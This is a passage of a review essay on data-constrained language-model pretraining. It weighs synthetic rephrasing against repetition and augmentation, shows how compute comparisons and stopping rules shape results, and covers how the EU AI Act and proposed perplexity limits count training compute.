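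The other published values suggest that the team read them from the oracle's unsmoothed scores. A score of 49.27% counts as 18.3 billion tokens, 49.79% as 32.0 billion and 50.27% as 34.1 billion. The first half point took 13.7 billion more tokens and the next only 2.1 billion, whereas on a smooth learning curve, which flattens as data grows, the second would have taken more than the first. The team may have trained the oracle for longer, and its score may have happened to reach 51.75% at about 67.6 billion tokens, but this is a guess. The unevenness also affects the main result. If SynPro had scored one point lower with 0.8 billion organic tokens, the same curve would have given it 18.3 billion equivalent tokens instead of 34.1 billion, and a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 5.2.

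### Knowledge from the generator

A generator has usually been trained on far more text than the corpus it rewrites. If it fills a gap in a document with information from its training data, the new model learns a fact that the corpus never contained, and that fact counts toward the corpus's measured effective data.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) present BeyondWeb, a product of their employer, the data curation company DatologyAI, in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens in four ways and averaged its accuracy over 14 tests. The model scored 45.5% with 10 billion tokens of web text repeated once, and 46.2% with 20 billion fresh tokens. It also scored 46.2% with 10 billion tokens of web text plus continuations written by Llama 3.1 8B. With BeyondWeb's text, it scored 50.4%.

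The study describes the 20 billion fresh tokens as an upper bound and concludes that BeyondWeb exceeded it. BeyondWeb's result would be 700% as a recovery ratio. This is partly because the oracle was weak. Its extra text was the other halves of the same paragraphs, which probably contained less new information than separate documents would. Maini and colleagues also acknowledge that the model that generated the continuations had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training. The same objection applies to BeyondWeb.

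They also tried rephrasing with four generators from different developers. Models trained on the rephrased text scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, and the generator that scored lowest on tests itself produced the best training text. Within the Llama family, text from generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters gave scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, likewise found that an 8-billion-parameter generator was better than a 3-billion-parameter one, but that a 70-billion-parameter one was no better than the 8-billion-parameter one and sometimes worse. Beyond a certain point, more knowledge evidently doesn't make better training text. But even the weakest of these generators had been trained on far more text than the corpus contains, so we can't tell from these comparisons how well a generator would do without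 outside knowledge.

Yu and Xiong answer with a control that comes close to that case. They took the 400-million-parameter model they had trained on repeated text, used FLAN to teach it to follow instructions, and made it the generator in place of OLMo2. The table compares this version with others, all with 0.8 billion organic tokens.

| Version | U_eq (billion tokens) | Average accuracy | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag |
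|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 48.0 | 51.2% | 36.9% | 43.0% |
| SynPro | 34.1 | 50.3% | 38.8% | 38.7% |
| SynPro with its own model as generator | 32.0 | 49.8% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| No influence reward | 17.8 | 49.1% | 37.0% | 36.5% |
| No rephrasing | 14.3 | 48.6% | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| No faithfulness reward | 13.8 | 48.5% | 32.0% | 36.0% |
| Same prompts, untrained generator | 13.8 | 48.5% | 32.6% | 35.4% |
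| No reformatting | 11.8 | 48.1% | 34.2% | 38.3% |
| No quality reward | 11.3 | 47.9% | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| Repetition | 6.6 | 46.8% | 33.6% | 35.2% |

The gain is 4.8-fold with the self-generated text, compared with 5.2-fold. The self-generated text keeps 86% of the accuracy improvement over repetition, slightly less than expected from the token counts, because both versions fall on the steep part of the oracle's curve. This is strong evidence that most of SynPro's gain over repetition does not depend on knowledge stored in OLMo2.

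Outside models still shape the text in this control. DataMan grades its quality. BERTScore, a measure based on another pretrained model, compares the meanings of original and rephrased documents, and Qwen3-1.7B checks that their structure matches. A second copy of Qwen3, which the team trained on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, evaluates the questions and answers. These models determine which of the generator's attempts it learns from, but they can't write facts into the text. FLAN also brings in text from outside the corpus. The team ran the control in a setting where SynPro trails the oracle, so the control doesn't support the claim that SynPro beats fresh text.

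The faithfulness results are further evidence that outside knowledge is not the main source of the gain. If it were, a generator with more freedom to depart from the source should produce better training text. But when the team removed the faithfulness reward, average accuracy fell by 1.8 points, and only 55% of the reformatted samples were faithful, compared with 96% for the full method. The judge that measured faithfulness also supplied the reward, so some of that difference may reflect the generator learning to score well with that particular judge. A separate check of names found a smaller difference. Recall of names from the original exceeded 80% in 76% of SynPro's samples and in 62% of the untrained generator's. When a generator this small adds facts, it probably gets more of them wrong than right, but a stronger one might add facts that are correct and useful.

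### Cleaner text than the oracle's

SynPro's rephrasing prompt includes an instruction to delete menus, advertising links, footers and other remains of the web page. The rephrased text has an average DataMan score of 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for the organic text. The oracle is trained on the original pages with this clutter, so some of SynPro's advantage could come from cleaning that a developer could also apply to fresh text. A direct control would be to rewrite the oracle's documents with the same generator and train a second oracle on the result.

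Without such a control, the version with no reformatting gives a rough limit. It still cleans and rephrases every document but closes only 29% of the gap to the oracle, while the full method closes 79%.

Maini and colleagues have better evidence, because they rewrote both ordinary and high-quality text. Adding ordinary web text to 10 billion high-quality tokens gave an accuracy of 45.6%, and adding a rewritten version of ordinary web text gave 48.6%. Rewriting the high-quality text gave 49.2%, compared with 45.5% for training on it twice. Rewriting therefore added 3.0 points for ordinary text and 3.7 for high-quality text, whereas it should have helped ordinary text more if the gain came mainly from removing clutter.

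This effect could be larger in the experiments by Kang and colleagues because they compared rephrased text with Common Crawl pages that had not been filtered for quality. They trained over 1,000 models, and at larger data budgets, those trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same held-out loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on web text alone. The speedup is likely to be smaller for a developer whose corpus is already clean.

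Cleaning can't be the whole explanation there either. If it were, training only on rephrased text should have worked best, but it was no faster than training on raw web pages.

### Questions that look like the tests

All nine tests behind SynPro's main results are multiple choice. Its reformatting prompt specifies yes-or-no questions, questions with several options, comparisons and reading comprehension. A model trained on millions of such items might score higher because it is familiar with the format. The influence reward could add to this effect because it is higher for text that becomes easier to predict after training on FLAN's tasks. SynPro also uses FLAN to decide when to stop training, so text that resembles FLAN's tasks may prolong a run.

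SynPro's gain on CommonsenseQA required questions with correct answers, and the question form alone did not help. The untrained generator received the same prompts and produced the same kinds of questions, but 57% of its samples had wrong or unsupported answers. The model trained on those samples scored 32.6% on CommonsenseQA, lower than the model trained with plain repetition.

Another way to control for familiarity is to fine-tune every model on the same data. Yu and Xiong fine-tuned their 1.1-billion-parameter models on FLAN, except for the oracle. Repetition gained 1.2 points and SynPro gained 0.8, which reduced SynPro's lead over repetition only from 4.1 points to 3.7, so most of that lead did not come from familiarity. SynPro's lead over the oracle was just 0.2 points before fine-tuning. If the oracle had gained as much as repetition did, it would have come out slightly ahead of SynPro.

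Experiments on real text can also measure the value of a familiar style. Maini and colleagues trained models on web pages alone and raised the share of interviews, forum answers and other conversational text from 3.7% to 50%. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.1%, and a share of 20% was enough for almost all of the increase. This gain of 0.9 points is much smaller than BeyondWeb's lead of 4.2 points over its oracle. Synthetic questions resemble test items more closely than forum posts do, so they could have a larger effect.

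Multiple-choice tests can also hide real differences. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) compared three ways of choosing synthetic text for a 400-million-parameter model: at random, by scoring each text alone, and by scoring whole groups of texts. Improvements on multiple-choice tests were nearly the same, at 4% to 5%. On tests where the model writes its own answer, they were 5%, 6% and 17%. Much of the 17% came from a single reading test, and with larger groups of text the three improvements were about 7%, 5% and 9%. This makes the contrast less certain, but it is still a good reason to include tests where the model writes its own answer. On LAMBADA, one such test, SynPro scored 40.1% and repetition 35.8%. The oracle's result is missing here too.

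### Leaked test questions

Some test questions are on the web, and some generators were trained on them. The usual filter, a search for shared 13-word passages like the one the Marin team ran, finds copied questions but can miss rephrased ones. Rewriting may therefore leave several versions of a leaked question in the training text.

FLAN is another possible route. The public collection includes training questions from several of SynPro's tests, such as ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag. Yu and Xiong state that their reference set does not overlap with the evaluation, which could mean that they removed these tasks altogether or only that the set contains no test questions. In the second case, the influence reward could steer the generators towards the tests without leaking any test questions.

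The study does not report searching the synthetic text for test questions. A thorough check would compare questions by meaning as well as wording, then recalculate the scores without any suspected matches. Testing on new questions written after the generator's training ended would be safer still.

Leaks may also have helped the oracle. Its training data contained 60 times as much web text as SynPro's 0.8 billion organic tokens, so it was more likely to include a test question in its original form. The published results don't show that leakage explains SynPro's lead on CommonsenseQA, and SynPro's pattern of wins doesn't fit a leak through FLAN well, since SynPro loses to the oracle on both PIQA and HellaSwag.

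### When web pages are the test

Held-out loss on web text avoids most of these problems, but it is biased against training text that doesn't resemble web pages. A model trained on tidy questions and answers may have learned as much about a subject as one trained on web pages and still predict new web pages less well. This bias may already have affected the web-text results of Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining.

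Synthetic text also covers a narrower range. Jiao and Xiong compared 1,000 rephrased documents with 1,000 web pages and found that the rephrased documents varied less in their tokens, density of information and estimated value for training. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary. They point out that tokens frequent in the test text but rare in the training text, such as Danish and Turkish words, raise the loss.

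Mixtures of web pages and rephrased text did better than rephrased text alone partly because the web pages supply variety, while the rephrased text presents content more clearly. In tests of ten different shares, the best share of clean, encyclopaedia-like rephrasing was consistently about 30%. For textbook chapters that a generator wrote from outlines, it was often below 5% in small runs. Similarity to the test text can't be the only factor, because raw Common Crawl had the word frequencies closest to the test texts and still did worse than the mixtures.

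Reporting loss separately for web pages and for other kinds of text would show how much of a difference in loss is due to style. Ending every model's training with a short phase on ordinary web text would also show this. If a model's deficit disappears after that phase, it was due to unfamiliar style rather than missing knowledge.

### Is a paraphrase worth more than a repeat?

Qin and colleagues compared the two directly. They used SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write up to 16 paraphrases of each document as questions, lists of frequently asked questions, tables, or mathematical or encyclopaedic text. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on a single pass through the originals and the paraphrases. They then used the losses to estimate R*, the most that each method can add, as a multiple of the original corpus.

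At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the published constants give these ceilings:

| Parameters | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |

Paraphrases clearly work better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition clearly works better above about 190 million. With less text per parameter, the crossover moves to larger models. The paper is not quite consistent about how far it moves. It recommends paraphrases for models of up to 600 million parameters with fewer than 20 unique tokens per parameter. But its analysis of the 600-million-parameter model shows no significant advantage for paraphrases at any ratio, and a significant advantage for repetition above about 8 tokens per parameter.

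SynPro's experiments used about 2 unique tokens per parameter. For a 400-million-parameter model at that ratio, the same constants give a ceiling of about 40 for paraphrases and 12 for repetition, which agrees with SynPro's large advantage at this size. For 2 billion parameters, the ceilings are about 5 and 6, so repetition should be slightly better, but Yu and Xiong found SynPro worth 3.4 times as much. The prediction at this size is an extrapolation, since the model is more than three times as large as any used to fit the law.

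The two studies also use different measures. Qin and colleagues measure loss on held-out text from the same mixture as their originals, which disadvantages tables and question lists. They report that downstream results follow this loss along a single curve, whether a model trained on repeats or paraphrases, which suggests that the choice of measure matters little. But the curve covers models that differ more than 40-fold in size, so a gain of two or three points from a familiar format would be hard to see on it. Their accuracy tests also leave out CommonsenseQA, SciQ and ARC, where SynPro does best.

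The difference in the share of synthetic text probably matters more. In the experiments of Qin and colleagues, adding paraphrases also reduced the share of original text. With one paraphrase of equal length per document, half of the training text is synthetic, and with 16 it is 94%. Kang and colleagues found that a synthetic share of about 30% worked best, and they also saw high shares become less favourable as models grew. The low ceiling for large models may therefore be due as much to the high synthetic share as to the paraphrases themselves. A fairer test would hold the synthetic share at about a third, repeat the originals and the paraphrases as needed, and compare the result with pure repetition at the same number of tokens.

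### New views without a generator

Augmentation can test the effect of variety by itself. It alters the original text during training, without a generator that could add knowledge, clean up the source or write test questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of web text for 100 epochs or more. With unaltered text, the loss reached its minimum of 4.015 after 16 epochs and then rose.

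Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841. Reading half of the sequences backwards gave 3.910. Training the model to predict usually the next token, but sometimes one up to five places ahead, gave 3.870. The best combination, with only 5% random tokens, reached 3.805 after 68 epochs. A model can therefore learn more from the same text when the text changes from one pass to the next, even though the changes add no information.

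The results also show that altering the training text helps less when the new format is far from that of the test. One alteration moved the middle of a text to its end, so the model had to predict it from the text on both sides. This lowered the minimum loss only to 3.947, and with further training the loss soon rose above that of the unaltered run. Another had the model predict a token one to five places ahead, with each distance equally likely. It brought no gain (4.016), because the model practised ordinary next-token prediction only a fifth of the time.

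The methods ranked differently by accuracy than by loss. The model with the lowest loss averaged 42.9% on five tests, while one with a clearly higher loss averaged 43.3%. At this size, most of the scores are close to guessing, so the difference means little. Chen and colleagues also checked whether reducing the learning rate at the end of training changes the order. Most losses changed by less than 0.02, but one method's loss fell by 0.086, which moved it ahead of another method. Yu and Xiong compare their models without such a final phase, which is a reason for caution about SynPro's narrow leads.

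Augmentation may partly substitute for tuning. Kim and colleagues found that weight decay of 0.8 or more worked best for repeated text. Chen and colleagues used only 0.033, and hiding 15% of the tokens lowered their model's loss by 0.105. When Xu and colleagues hid tokens in models with strong weight decay, the loss fell by between 0.006 and 0.03. The procedures differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit of varied text comes from reducing overfitting, which a developer can also do by tuning weight decay.

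## What has to be held equal when two training budgets are compared?

Two training runs can be equal in at least six ways, and a comparison can rarely match them all:

- Unique tokens, U. Neither run has more different text to learn from than the other.
- Tokens processed, D. Both runs train on the same number of tokens, counting repeats and synthetic text.
- Training compute, about 6ND. Matching this is the same as matching D only if the models are the same size.
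- Total compute, which adds the cost of writing synthetic text, including text that the developer later discards.
- Compute at inference, the cost of using the finished model.
- The stopping rule. Either every run ends after a set number of tokens, or each run ends when it stops improving.

An invented example shows how much it matters what is held equal. A team has 10 billion unique tokens and wants a model with 1 billion parameters. It can repeat the text, add synthetic versions of it, or train four models and average their predictions. Its generator has 1.5 billion parameters, so reading an original token and writing a synthetic one takes about as much compute as training the model on one token. The table gives held-out losses, and every row uses the same 10 billion unique tokens.

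| What else is equal | Repetition | Synthetic text | Four models | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, enough for 40 billion tokens | 2.84 | 2.81 | 2.92 | Synthetic text |
| Total compute, enough for 70 billion tokens | 2.80 | 2.81 | 2.87 | Repetition |
| Stopping rule: train until improvement ends | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.71 | Four models |
| The same stopping rule and equal compute at inference | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.82 | Synthetic text |

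In the second row, writing 30 billion synthetic tokens uses three sevenths of the budget. The repetition run uses that share for three more passes. In the last row, each of the four models is limited to 250 million parameters, because together they must take no more compute to run than a single large one.

Published comparisons differ in the same way. Qin and colleagues exclude the compute used to write paraphrases from their training compute, arguing that the writing can be done separately from training. Their generator has 1.7 billion parameters, so writing one token takes about 3.4 billion operations. Training a 600-million-parameter model on that token takes about as many, but training a 30-million-parameter model takes only a nineteenth as many. Paraphrases beat repetition most clearly in the small models, where leaving out the generation compute favors paraphrases most. The omission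 matters less if the developer uses the same paraphrases to train many models.

### Three ways to compare model sizes

Chai and Xiong tested whether larger models tolerate more or less repetition using three experimental designs, and each design gave a different trend. The table applies their formula for the harm from repetition, which depends on z = (R − 1)N/U, to four epochs of training, without accounting for embeddings.

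| Held equal | Unique tokens, 100M model | Unique tokens, 1B model | Predicted extra loss, 100M model | Predicted extra loss, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 2 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| U/N = 2.5 | 0.25 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| D/N = 20 | 0.5 billion | 5 billion | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The extra loss, in bits per byte, is relative to a run on the same number of fresh tokens.

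Chai and Xiong trained eight models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens of web text. The three smallest were still not clearly getting worse after 64 epochs. For the other five, the best number of epochs fell as the models grew, from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and then 3.6 at 2 billion. Halving the unique tokens per parameter lowers the best number of epochs by about 30%.

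The second epoch helped larger models more, lowering the loss by 0.031 for the model with 14 million parameters and by 0.065 for the one with 2 billion. By 16 epochs, however, the largest model was worse than after one. Repetition would therefore seem to suit large models better in a comparison of one and two epochs, but worse in a comparison of one and 16.

With U/N fixed at 2.5, the best epoch count for web text stayed near four at every model size, while for GitHub code it fell from 3.1 to 2.5 as the models grew. A developer can therefore find the best epoch count with a small model and use roughly the same count for a large one, provided that the unique text grows in proportion to the model.

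In the third design, which fixed D/N at 20, heavy partial repetition of web text raised the loss less in larger models, as noted earlier. On code, the increase also fell, from 0.034 at 45 million parameters to 0.027 at 1.2 billion. When half of the training tokens came from a subset that appeared only twice, instead of eight times, the loss rose by at most 0.004 at any size.

The third result is weaker evidence for an advantage of size than it looks, because N here leaves out the embeddings. Embeddings add 71% to the smallest model's parameter count but 8% to the largest's. When all parameters are counted, the smallest model had about 12 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 18. Chai and Xiong calculate that this difference alone should reduce the harm by 22% to 39%, and they measured reductions of 33% on web text and 21% on code. Size may therefore have had little effect.

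### Why earlier studies seemed to disagree

These designs explain several conflicting results. Chai and Xiong cite a 2023 study of T5 language models by Xue and colleagues, who fixed U and found that repetition harmed larger models more. In the runs behind the four-epoch rule, z was only about 0.6. When Hernandez and colleagues repeated a tiny subset many times, z for that subset was very large, and the models got much worse. The formula gives the right direction for the effects in all three cases, but this is only a modest test because it doesn't check their size.

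A fourth design fixes both U and D/N, as Kazdan and colleagues did in their experiments with exact copies. Making the model ten times larger then raises z about a hundredfold, because the number of passes rises tenfold and the unique tokens per parameter fall to a tenth. The formula therefore predicts the unexpectedly fast growth in harm that they attributed to larger models recognising texts with the same meaning. However, the formula comes from runs with at most 16 epochs, and some of the pools in their experiments required far more epochs than that.

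### Schedules and stopping rules

To save compute, a researcher might train one long run and treat its intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) as shorter runs. Chai and Xiong show that this can reverse a result. They trained models with 45 million parameters to compare two ways of repeating text. One run made eight passes over the whole corpus. The other drew half its tokens from a subset that appeared 32 times and the rest from fresh text.

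Halfway through training, the whole-corpus run had the lower extra loss, 0.068 compared with 0.116. Over the final fifth of training, while the learning rate fell to zero, its extra loss rose from 0.113 to 0.169. The other run's extra loss stayed near 0.14, so the whole-corpus run became the worse of the two in the last tenth of training.

Halfway through an eight-epoch run, the model has made only four passes, so most of the harm from repeating data is still to come, and its learning rate is still high. Separate runs with their own schedules avoid both problems. Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs add up to 63 passes, which takes only about twice the compute of the longest run alone.

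Even with proper schedules, a comparison at equal compute can understate the value of repetition if the baseline should have stopped earlier. Chai and Xiong's 2-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.054 after one pass over 1 billion tokens, 0.964 after four and 1.550 after 32. A method that processed 32 billion tokens would beat the 32-epoch baseline by about 0.5 even if its loss were no lower than after a single pass. The four-epoch run is a much better baseline and uses an eighth of the compute.

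Training each method to saturation, the point where it stops improving, removes this unfairness. The comparison then shows how much each method can get out of a corpus when compute is plentiful, but not which method uses compute better, because the runs can differ greatly in length. SynPro's main run, for example, was more than four times as long as the plain repetition run.

Some methods help only in long runs, so whether they seem to work can depend on the stopping rule. One such method, BPE-dropout, randomly varies how words are split into tokens, so that a repeated text doesn't look the same each time. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, it raised the loss by 0.021 after one epoch and by 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and by 0.154 after 16. Turning it off for the last fifth of training helped in runs of up to four epochs and hurt in the 16-epoch run. BPE-dropout also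 splits the same text into more tokens, so runs with and without it on equal amounts of text differ in both tokens and compute.

The point at which a model stops improving can be hard to recognise. The loss of Chai and Xiong's smallest model rose by 0.001 between 16 and 32 epochs, but a 64-epoch run showed no real upturn. Stopping at the first increase would have been a response to noise. Researchers should also choose the stopping point using development text that is separate from the final test text.

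### Small experiments that repeat too little

Developers usually choose their mix of training text with small experiments. In a run of D training tokens, a scarce source with U unique tokens and a share h of the mix gets R = hD/U passes. If the small experiment uses a sixteenth of the full run's training tokens but the whole scarce source, it makes a sixteenth as many passes over that source. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference can lead developers to choose a very bad mixture.

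One study mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web text that never repeated, and measured the loss on held-out Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% Wikipedia text, or about five passes over it. An ordinary experiment with a sixteenth of the tokens wrongly suggested training on Wikipedia alone, which meant two passes in the small experiment but would have meant 32 in the full run.

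Their remedy is to shrink every source by the same factor as the training budget:

R = h(D/16) / (U/16) = hD/U

When both runs made the same number of passes, the error fell from 0.85 to 0.10. With biomedical abstracts instead of Wikipedia, it fell from 0.70 to 0.15.

This is a large improvement, but an error of 0.10 is not small when measured in passes. The recommended share would be 5% or 25%, which means 1.6 or 8 passes when the best number was about five. How much compute matching saves also depends on the alternative. Without matching the repeats, Zhou and colleagues extrapolated from two experiments, with a sixteenth and an eighth of the tokens, and got an error of 0.09. That took 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tried, compared with 6% for the single matched experiment. Both methods require trying several mixtures, so even the matched method can use a sizeable part of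 the full run's compute.

Matching R also leaves the small experiment with a sixteenth as many unique tokens per parameter, because it trains the same model on a sixteenth of the text. In Chai and Xiong's formula, this makes z 16 times as large at the same number of passes. Repetition should therefore do more harm in the small experiment, making its estimate of the best share of scarce text too low. The results with two scarce sources fit this prediction. At 124 million parameters, the smallest experiment gave an estimate of 25%, while the best share was 55%. At 757 million, the estimate was 15% and the best share was 35%. Extrapolating from this experiment and a second, larger one removed the error for the larger model.

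The method failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters and did best with about 24 passes over Wikipedia in the full run. Zhou and colleagues think that the reduced corpus left it with too little distinct text. Shrinking the model together with the text would keep z about the same, but they didn't test this, because they used the same model size in the small and full runs.

### Turning better data into saved compute

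A gain in data has a simple relation to a gain in compute if every token improves equally. Suppose that each token of a new corpus is worth m tokens of the old one. Training on D new tokens then has the effect of training on mD old ones. Since the training compute is C = 6ND, the old corpus would have required

6N(mD) = mC

If the developer also chooses the best model size in each case, the compute gain is still m.

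The same doesn't hold for methods that get more out of scarce text by processing more tokens. SynPro, for example, has a multiplier of 5.2, but it took more compute than a single pass over the equivalent amount of fresh text would have. The multiplier therefore doesn't mean that a developer can reach the same result with a fifth of the compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used compute gains to compare better data with better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public corpus, and trained models on many combinations of the two. At a budget of 10^19 operations, six years of better data were worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes a 3.7-fold increase. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since the sum of a fixed effect for the data and one for the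 recipe explained 88% of the variance in the scores.

Patel and Han measured these gains with OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Benchmarks were a reasonable choice because loss on any single text would have favoured whichever corpus resembled it. But benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they trained with several seeds to reduce the noise. The tests may also favour recent corpora for reasons other than general quality, because makers of newer corpora train filters to pick text that raises measured performance. If those makers measured performance on similar question-answering tests, part of the 12-fold gain reflects selection for those tests.

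The small scale limits the result more. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, has about 9 billion tokens, so a model of that size could be trained without repeating any of it. The 12-fold gain would then come from better text, not more text. With 100 times the compute, the same ratio requires 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes over OpenWebText, and the larger size of newer corpora would also start to matter.

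Patel and Han expect the gain from quality to shrink in larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from messy text. The gain from quantity should grow at the same time, so the 12-fold figure could rise or fall with scale. They also point out that much of the work on model design has made very large training runs possible. The figure for recipes omits this benefit because a small experiment cannot measure it.

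### What European regulators count

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which obligations apply to a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training with more than 10^23 operations is one sign that a model counts as general-purpose, along with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may count as posing systemic risk, which brings further obligations.

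The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute used to generate synthetic data only in some cases. For models without systemic risk, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To judge whether a model poses systemic risk, they must add the compute used to generate any synthetic text that is not publicly accessible, including text they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

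The European Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text, because the Commission considers that such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The guidelines also exclude the compute spent on failed experiments in generating data and on training a parent model whose output a new model learns from.

As a result, two identical models can fall on different sides of the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. Another 100-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens to produce the synthetic part of that text, which took 2 × 10^24 operations. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold, if the synthetic text is private, but it stays at 9 × 10^24 if the text is public. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by 30%, which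 is more than the difference in this example.

The Commission's guidelines count repeated tokens in full. In one of their examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters makes 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. This counts as 10 trillion training tokens and about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, above the level for general-purpose models. Under the discount law of Muennighoff and colleagues, no number of passes could make that corpus worth more than about 1 trillion unique tokens. One pass over that much fresh text would take only 1.6 × 10^22 operations. Compute is easier to verify than equivalent data, but under a compute threshold this model counts the same as one trained on ten times as much effective text.

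### Limits based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes comparing developers by the results of their training runs instead of their training budgets. He suggests that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. This avoids having to decide how to count repeated or synthetic tokens, because the loss already reflects what the model learned from them. The approach requires a measure of perplexity that is comparable across companies.

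Perplexity per token can't be compared fairly between models that split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. In an invented example, one model splits a passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, and another splits it into 35 with an average loss of 0.50. Both have a total loss of 17.5, so they predicted the passage equally well, although the second looks much closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, as Chai and Xiong do, removes the difference.

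The companies would also have to use the same test text. Raschka notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that OpenAI measured its published figures on held-out code. A model trained on little code would do worse on that than on other text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

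Larsen and colleagues worry more about gaming. Developers normally want a low perplexity, but under a limit they would benefit from a high one. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and could still be very capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but some cases are unclear, such as when a developer changes the tokenizer or trains a model to predict hidden tokens. The usual loss for masked diffusion models, for example, is only an upper bound on the true prediction error, so these models would seem further from the limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal overall, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development and would also like limits on improvements in training methods.

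Models with equal perplexity can also differ in ability, because developers train them further after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with the same perplexity before that further training, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose over time at 52% of the rate for the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or mixed text. He is unsure whether it also holds for the leading companies' closed models.
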